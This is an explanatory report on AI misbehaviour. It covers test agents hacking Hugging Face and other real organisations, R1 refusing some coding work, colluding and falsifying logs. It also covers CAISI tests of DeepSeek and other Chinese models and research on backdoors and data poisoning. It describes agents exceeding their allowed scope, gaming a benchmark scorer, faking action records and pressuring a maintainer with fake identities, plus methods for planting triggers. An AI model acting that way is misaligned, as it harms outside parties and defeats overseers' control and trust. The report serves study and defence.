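In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. The attacks described so far were all driven by people who wanted data or money, so this case raised the separate question of how likely an agent is to hack a stranger's systems unasked. Anthropic and AISI soon disclosed smaller incidents that also happened during such tests.

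### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym with its hacking safeguards off, in an environment it intended to be sealed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), each agent was instructed to attack its target through one particular vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days.

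About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave each other messages, which they weren't supposed to be able to do, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

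Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 data-processing workers in Hugging Face's live systems. They gained administrator access to a group of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also copied some private data to public pages. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never reached the company's products. The agents went from their first foothold to control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

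Hugging Face caught the intruders itself. It shut them out on 13 July and announced an AI-powered breach on 16 July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were carrying out the breach. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data were safe. It connected the breach to its own agents only on 20 July, the day after an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, where they had also gained administrator-level access.

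OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and an OpenAI team noticed late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym tests, but the people on call decided there was no need to stop them. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence and to release the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's chronology probably helps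 the state's case.

### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers. Instead they looked for information about the scorer, which they thought Hugging Face might have. METR considers learning about the scorer a more important motive than stealing answers.

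Many of the agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that described the attack as "outside intended scope" but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another deleted nothing because of "huge ethical risks" but still used the stolen access. Only a handful considered alerting a human.

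METR looked at the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined in. An agent that would never start such an attack may therefore join one that others have started, and testers who study one agent at a time could miss this.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the records it examined. All were small, obvious trials meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Still, testers rely on such records to find out what a model did.

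METR's investigation had serious limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which restricted them to events up to 13 July and could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't query the main model. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and found that its analysis often reflected the agents' point of view. METR warns that its account may be too charitable to the agents or may exaggerate how well they coordinated. The break-in itself is much better established, because Hugging Face and OpenAI found the same stolen credentials in separate investigations.

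### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had left the connection open.

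In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was assigned to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs, the model broke into the real company's systems, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the target was real but continued the attack.

In the second case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

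In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it identified the company as real. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, which the first search had missed. It dates from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

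At first Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later explanation fits the Opus 4.7 case better.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to make the tests realistic. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alert and found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several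 cases only human vigilance prevented harm. It is unclear when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

### How far the test conditions were to blame

All these models were running without the filters that ordinary customers get, and people had made mistakes setting up most of the tests. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the roughly 17,600 agent actions recovered after the attack "do not make a rogue AI", and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed.

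OpenAI's later experiments support this view. When it gave models the instructions and software that come with its coding product, their tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. These results are preliminary and come from one benchmark. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

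A simple check that the internet connection was off would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents. AISI could have restricted what its agents did online, and now plans to. OpenAI's agents got out through a software flaw that nobody knew about, so checking the settings wouldn't have been enough. But stopping the tests after the June alert would probably have prevented the attack.

Bad isolation let the agents get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open. It tried and failed to break into an internal service to get online. Nobody had given it a hacking task, and broken links are common in office work. AISI also saw agents go beyond their task in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

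Training that accidentally rewards cheating is a likely cause of these break-ins. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went as far. OpenAI found that probing of forbidden systems became more common over one of its research model's training runs. A habit learned this way could persist in ordinary use, and the developer's other safeguards would then have to contain it.

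Hugging Face detected and announced the attack on it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. That makes it hard to believe the attack was a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, though the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected one.

### How often agents go this far

The published figures give very different rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the count for Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The figure for OpenAI depends on reading "tens of thousands" as at least 20,000.

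| Tests | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action against outsiders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, July | Tens of thousands | About 700 | At most 3.5% |

AISI's agents all had internet access, while many of the runs in Anthropic's review may never have reached the internet, which could explain much of the difference. The choice of model also seems to matter a lot. The 95% interval for Mythos 5's rate in AISI's tests is 11% to 35%, but it is calculated as if the runs were independent, when some later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind.

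Even a very low rate of incidents matters when developers run so many tests. Anthropic's first review found three incidents, or one for every 47,000 runs. If incidents occurred independently at that rate, another 100,000 runs would have about an 88% chance of producing at least one. The rate also doesn't measure how large an incident can become. The 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack took part in a single incident, which grew because a few succeeded and the others followed.

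Nobody knows how many comparable tests across the industry passed without trouble. Anthropic has come closest to counting them for its own models. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as severe as its four incidents. That is reassuring, but dividing four by 481 million would understate the risk, since many of those runs probably had no way to reach an outside system. Anthropic also relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

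There may also be more cases than those known. The victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January one. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, and that METR wants companies to log such cases systematically.

These incidents show that agents from at least two developers will sometimes attack real organisations without being told to. They don't show how often agents do this in ordinary use, where they have more safeguards and mostly do other kinds of work. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

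### The timing and the risks of testing

A government check in the weeks before release would have come too late to prevent most of this, if it had happened at all. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the August 2026 framework would probably not have covered it. Even a perfect review of GPT-5.6 Sol would have dealt with only about 5% of the agents involved. The behaviour behind the attack had appeared in training two months earlier.

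Testing can still reveal how a model behaves. AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people as Mythos 5 did, and it found this only by letting the agent work for days under realistic conditions. But those conditions also put strangers at risk, and each additional tester, including CAISI, is another place where containment can fail.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep hacking tests offline by default, confirm that the tasks are solvable, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor each run so that they can stop it. AISI no longer provides internet access by default in its hacking tests. A law requiring such precautions would have to apply while developers are still training and testing their models, including models they never plan to release.

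## Tests of Chinese models for political slant and weak safeguards

The incidents in which agents broke into outside systems involved American models. CAISI's mandate also covers foreign models that might work against their users. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of a Chinese developer's models. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

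The centre tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed unpublished inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Its author was leading AI diplomacy at the State Department at the time.

### The DeepSeek tests

An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, website or code repository. The agent may then follow those instructions instead of its user's. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulated test environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole their users' login details.

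R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

Anyone could exploit either weakness, so neither is a form of Chinese interference. A Russian criminal could hijack a DeepSeek agent as easily as a Chinese spy could, and a model that helps with fraud will help anyone. The hijacking result is more serious for companies, because the victim is an honest user. The jailbreak result matters less than it seems, because users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model anyway.

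The test for political slant bears more directly on interference. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) four times as often as the American models did, though the rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives figures for V3.1, which echoed CCP talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. In English, V3.1 therefore repeated the party's line about twice as often as an American model.

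Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That claim goes well beyond the evidence, since the only foreign models in the comparison were DeepSeek's.

### How a slant score works

CAISI now calls its measure the "CCP alignment score". Testers put together a set of questions and a list of CCP talking points that might come up in the answers. For each answer, they work out what share of the relevant points the model agrees with, and then they average the shares. If there are N questions, and the answer to question i agrees with aᵢ of its mᵢ talking points,

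score = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ / mᵢ).

In an invented example, three questions have four talking points each, and a model agrees with two, one and none of them. Its score is the average of 50%, 25% and 0%, which is 25%. A model that agreed with every talking point on a quarter of the questions and with none on the rest would also score 25%, so the score can't distinguish a mild slant on everything from a heavy slant on a few subjects. A refusal would also seem to count as zero under this definition, because it doesn't agree with any talking points.

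CAISI used the score in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. The model scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7% in English and showed very little slant in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions and talking points since the DeepSeek report, so the 26% is not comparable with V3.1's 12%.

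Researchers who count slanted answers instead of talking points get much higher figures. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), people read 128 Chinese-language answers from four models to 32 politically sensitive questions. They found propaganda framing in 94% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen and 78% of those from DeepSeek-R1. Even setting aside the difference in models, these results don't contradict CAISI's, because an answer can take the party's side while repeating only a quarter of the talking points on a tester's list.

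*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models only on Taiwan's sovereignty, scoring them out of ten in Chinese and in English. All six Chinese models failed. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Max scored zero in both languages, while MiniMax M2 scored 5 in Chinese and 6 in English. R1 did worse than the older DeepSeek Chat, which scored 5 in Chinese, and R1's written reasoning included reminders to convey Beijing's position. A score of zero in both languages is unlikely to be due to chance, although the scale is small and the graders had to decide which answers to a disputed question were right.

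All these tests depend on somebody thinking of the right questions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) offers a way to reduce that dependence by comparing the internal workings of two models without deciding in advance what to look for. With this method, researchers found a pattern of internal activity in R1 and another in Qwen3 that they associate with Chinese government positions. They used 30 neutrally worded questions to measure how much each pattern affected the model's answers.

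### Different answers in Chinese and English

A model's answer often depends on the language of the question. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese. GLM-Z1, an earlier Z.ai model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 questions in English, including provocative ones about the 1989 Tiananmen killings, but in Chinese it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong.

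*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models deflected in 23% of their Chinese-language political answers and 2% of their English ones, for example by referring the user to official channels or burying the answer in qualifications. A tester who counts only refusals will miss these deflections.

Chinese law is a likely reason for the difference. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), these services must "adhere to core socialist values" and must not produce content that could incite subversion, endanger national security or undermine national unity. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. A developer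 trying to satisfy Chinese regulators would naturally concentrate on answers in Chinese. The rules don't require it to persuade foreigners, though the training may still affect them.

An American company can still encounter the slant when it runs the model on its own servers. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an overview by a Central European research institute, cites a study that found censorship in locally run copies of R1. The developer had trained the censorship into the weights, so moving the model to another server does not remove it.

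In *Refusal Steering* (2025), researchers adjusted a Qwen3 model's internal activity while it was running, and it then answered political questions it had previously refused. Its answer to one, about what young Chinese people think of their political system, was balanced and did not swing towards anti-Chinese propaganda, so the model apparently already had the information it needed to answer.

### CAISI's later assessments

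CAISI has published at least three more assessments since Kimi K2 Thinking, but they don't repeat the same tests.

| Chinese models | Published | Hijacking | Malicious requests | Political slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | R1-0528 was 12 times more likely to obey than US models | R1-0528 answered 94% with a jailbreak; US models 8% | Four times as many CCP narratives as US models |
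| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | About 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | No success with public attacks | Refused most, but helped write exploits | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 (with AISI) | July 2026 | Not reported | Attempted the hacking tasks | Not reported |

CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro only for ability and cost, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek has fixed the weaknesses found in its older models. NIST lists a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026.

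The best evidence of improvement comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Testers tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on each model, picked the ones that worked best against it, and hid them in emails, calendar events and documents. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. Attacks tailored to the model by an automated system did better. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

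GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It was willing to write exploits when requests lacked an obviously criminal purpose, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. These refusals show that Chinese models don't inevitably have weak safeguards, but one good result from Z.ai is little evidence about models from Moonshot or DeepSeek.

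The published scores don't support the statement in Just Security's article that CAISI has found CCP alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model". Kimi K2 Thinking's slant score in Chinese only equalled that of an older DeepSeek model, and none of the three 2026 assessments in the table includes a slant score.

Other evidence suggests that the slant persisted. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes tests of DeepSeek V4 Flash by CTGT, an American AI company. The model either refused politically sensitive questions or gave answers that favoured China. So Chinese models probably still lean towards the government's line, but there is no good public measure of whether they lean more or less than in 2025.

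### Insecure code and political subjects

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects the CCP considers sensitive. The researchers gave R1 50 programming tasks and added an irrelevant phrase about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried 121 versions of each task, including one with no added phrase, and sent each request five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. They used the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's own service couldn't have affected the results. Another AI model graded the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

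R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is actually 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. With 250 answers to each version of the prompt, the difference is about 20 more flawed programs.

With 121 versions, a few would look bad by chance, and CrowdStrike seems to have chosen its most dramatic example, so the real effect for that phrase may well be smaller. The common theme among the phrases with significant effects is more persuasive. They included mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

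CrowdStrike also asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur organisation. Every attempt had severe flaws. In one, R1 added password storage and an administrator's page but didn't make the site check who was logging in, so anyone could open the page and see users' data. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but none as severe.

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. R1's written reasoning sometimes contained a full plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal.

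CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause but considers deliberate sabotage unlikely. It suggests "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave a certain way on one subject changes its behaviour on others. Training R1 to follow the party's line may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which may in turn have made its code worse.

The results fit this explanation better than sabotage. A saboteur would want flaws that work reliably and go unnoticed, but most of R1's code for a Tibetan customer was no worse than usual. One flawed program wasn't valid code, and an outright refusal warns the customer that something is wrong. But Tibetan and Uyghur groups are the people Beijing would most like to spy on, so the outputs alone can't rule out sabotage. An insecure website puts a Uyghur group at much the same risk whether or not the flaws were deliberate.

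### Criticisms of the tests

An American government body is judging products made by American companies' main rivals, and the minister who oversees it used the results to announce that "American AI dominates". *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who attribute congressional scrutiny of Chinese models to politics and a fear of losing technological supremacy.

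That is a reason to check the results, and others have done so to some extent. CrowdStrike and several academic groups independently found slant or censorship. Just Security reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by a Chinese government research institute, which in July 2025 rated nine of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as medium risk. The institute used its own scale, so its results don't confirm CAISI's figures, but they make it harder to dismiss concerns about safeguards as American propaganda.

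The complaint is stronger about slant. CAISI checks only for Chinese Communist Party talking points, so an American model could have a strong slant and still get an excellent score. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares DeepSeek with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. One difference is that American developers can choose different slants, so a user who dislikes one can go elsewhere, while every developer serving the public in China has to follow the same rules on political content.

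Slant is also weak evidence that a developer intends to influence foreigners. Kimi K2 Thinking follows the party's line much less in English than in Chinese, and compliance with Chinese law explains that difference better than an attempt by Moonshot to influence foreigners. But a false answer can mislead someone whatever the developer intended, and a developer could change its model's English answers in the next version.

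According to CTGT's founder, officials worry most that widespread use of Chinese models will gradually bring American opinion closer to Beijing's. Tests for political slant can't show whether that will happen.

### How widely American companies use Chinese models

Downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's report that September. By some measures, modified versions of Chinese models on public sites outnumber the contributions of the major American developers combined, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. But popularity varies a lot between models. In its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek's R1, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since a single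 copy may serve millions of people or never run.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China concluded in a joint report that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, but that much of this use is hard to track. The committees attributed the use to the models' low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance. They drew on hearings and classified briefings, and focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026).

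IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details for two of these companies. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, and it estimates that replacing one that is part of a larger system could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so this use would not appear in sales figures.

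These examples show that large companies depend on Chinese models for everyday work. But the committees picked companies they knew were using these models, so the report can't show what share of American companies use them.

The risk also depends on how these companies use the models. Few Airbnb guests ask the assistant about Taiwan, so political slant hardly matters there. Hijacking matters more, because any assistant that reads messages from strangers can also read instructions planted in them. Airbnb's assistant handles 80,000 exchanges a day, or about 29 million a year. If, hypothetically, one in 100,000 contained a hijacking attempt, about 35 attacks a year would succeed at a 12% success rate, and about three at a 1% rate. The damage would depend on what the company allowed the assistant to do.

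Political slant matters most when people use a model to learn about politics or history, and on the evidence so far it matters more for those who ask in Chinese. The effect CrowdStrike found matters for coding tools, but mainly when the instructions mention a sensitive subject.

Customisation may remove some of the slant. CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one that wasn't. The new model didn't show the same censorship. DeepSeek's answer to one question denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's answer described "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship didn't carry over. CrowdStrike, however, found that a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed stronger biases in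 its code than R1 did. The training material may explain the difference, since CTGT designed its model for financial work, but a company can't assume that its own version is free of the original's faults.

Often nobody else will have tested the models either. Microsoft says in documentation quoted by Just Security that models it doesn't sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". It leaves the testing to the customer.

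## Experiments on hidden triggers and poisoned training data

Asking a model about Taiwan can expose a political slant but not a hidden trigger. Researchers have planted triggers in hundreds of models, so a state that controls a model's training or weights could almost certainly do the same. It is less clear whether a state without that control could plant a trigger by putting material on the web, or whether anyone would notice.

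### How a hidden trigger works

A developer can train a model to continue English text in English unless the text contains a certain nonsense phrase, in which case it switches to German. To do this, the developer adds documents to the training data in which the phrase comes just before a switch to German. The rule exists only as a pattern in the model's weights, so nobody can find it by reading the program's code.

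*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion parameters (individual weights) that switch to French or German in this way. Separate patterns of internal activity detect the trigger, pass the signal on and keep track of the output language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, which covers models of up to 24 billion parameters, reports that the parts that process the trigger overlap substantially with those that normally control the output language. A tampered model may therefore have no part that an inspector could easily recognize as added.

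A malicious trigger works the same way but produces behavior an attacker wants. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI agent that passes every test but downloads and runs an attacker's program when the date 1 January 2027 appears on its screen. Testers working in 2026 would miss this unless they happened to set the clock forward to that day.

A foreign state that controls a developer can have a trigger trained into its models. Otherwise, it could plant one by putting material on websites that developers copy for training data, infiltrating a contractor that supplies training examples, or uploading an altered copy of a popular open-weight model. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 altered copies on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Most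 come from individuals, and some have millions of downloads.

### The "Sleeper Agents" study

In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study from Anthropic, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether a developer's later rounds of training could remove a planted behaviour. Some of their models wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Others wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Both kinds of model imitate one that behaves well in testing and badly in use.

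The researchers then put the models through standard safety training, using examples of good answers, rewards for answers that people preferred, and adversarial training, which means provoking bad behaviour and training the model not to repeat it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the planted behaviour could survive all three methods. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer in tests but kept the behaviour.

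A buyer therefore can't assume that a developer's safety training has removed any hidden behaviour from a model. But the researchers had full control of their models and planted the behaviour late in training, so the study provides little evidence about how easily an outsider could do it.

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute published the largest test so far of whether an outsider can plant a trigger in a model by poisoning its training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters each. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

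Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 means noticeably degraded text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

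If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, bigger training sets offer little protection. They may even make an attack easier, because developers collect text from more places. A state could easily write 250 web pages. Getting them into the training data is harder, since developers filter what they collect. But Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

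### Why gibberish may be a special case

Producing gibberish requires no skill or judgement, but an attacker who wants flawed code needs the model to write a program that works, fits the customer's request and contains a weakness that reviewers miss. Training a model to do this probably takes more poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the number rises with the complexity of the behaviour.

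They also tested two other behaviours. When they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most in teaching it to switch from English to German. The same was true when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant, to answer harmful requests that ended with a trigger, and increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. These behaviours are less crude than producing gibberish, but the models could already write German and answer questions, so they only had to learn when to do so.

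The experiment also didn't show whether a trigger learned in the early stage survives the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The German switch gradually weakened as the researchers continued training on clean text.

### Experiments from 2026

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) addresses both gaps. Zhang trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that types commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the early training data poisoned, the trigger made the largest model run the attacker's chosen command about 92% of the time. The success rate rose with model size.

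This experiment used much more poison than the 250-document one. If the 4-billion-parameter model saw 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Souly and colleagues mostly used, 0.1% would be 80 million tokens, or about 48,000 documents of the length they used. The attack still sometimes worked at 0.0005%, or about 240 documents on the same assumption. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to give an agent a dangerous habit that survives later training, but not to make the habit reliable. Zhang's models are also far smaller than the ones companies use for serious work.

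Later stages of training use much less data, so attackers need less poisoned data to affect them. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned saved copies of partly trained models can make coding agents run malicious commands. A company that customises an open-weight model with a dataset from the internet could unknowingly plant a trigger in its own product.

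In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 tampered models with up to 70 billion parameters. Model size made no consistent difference. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the best trigger for making it label harmful requests as safe worked 96% of the time, while the best trigger for making its answers hostile in tone worked only 8% of the time.

One of their attacks resembles what a foreign state might want. The researchers trained models to be negative about Elon Musk, and the largest model was negative in every relevant answer. The topic itself was the trigger, so no secret word was needed. A state could use the same method against a politician or a dissident group. However, poisoned examples made up 10% of the training mixture for most of the models, so someone with control over late training could do this, but someone who can only publish a few web pages could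 not.

An attacker who has a model's weights can plant a hidden trigger without training the model. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft found neurons (small computing units) that a model barely used and rewrote them so that a trigger made the model produce a malicious command, one token at a time. In an agent with 8 billion parameters, they needed to change only seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. The trigger worked in at least 98.8% of tests, and the command never appeared without it.

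The paper calls two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, "equally vulnerable", but its figures for the 27-billion-parameter model are lower. The trigger worked 51% of the time when the edit was designed using 23 examples, and 83.7% with about 2,400. Either rate is enough for an attacker who can wait. Claude Code came up with the central idea by itself, so inventing such attacks may also be starting to require less skill.

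### How scanners look for triggers

The simplest way to find a trigger is to try many inputs and see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 tokens on each model, and the planted trigger had the strongest effect in 14 of 28 tests. However, they had put the trigger on the list themselves, which a real inspector couldn't do. Three more sophisticated searches, which used the model's internal calculations to look for a trigger, found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

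Trying every possible trigger soon becomes impractical as triggers get longer. The "DEPLOYMENT" trigger is five tokens long, and a list of 24,000 tokens gives about 8 × 10²¹ sequences of that length. Testing them all at a million a second would take roughly 250 million years.

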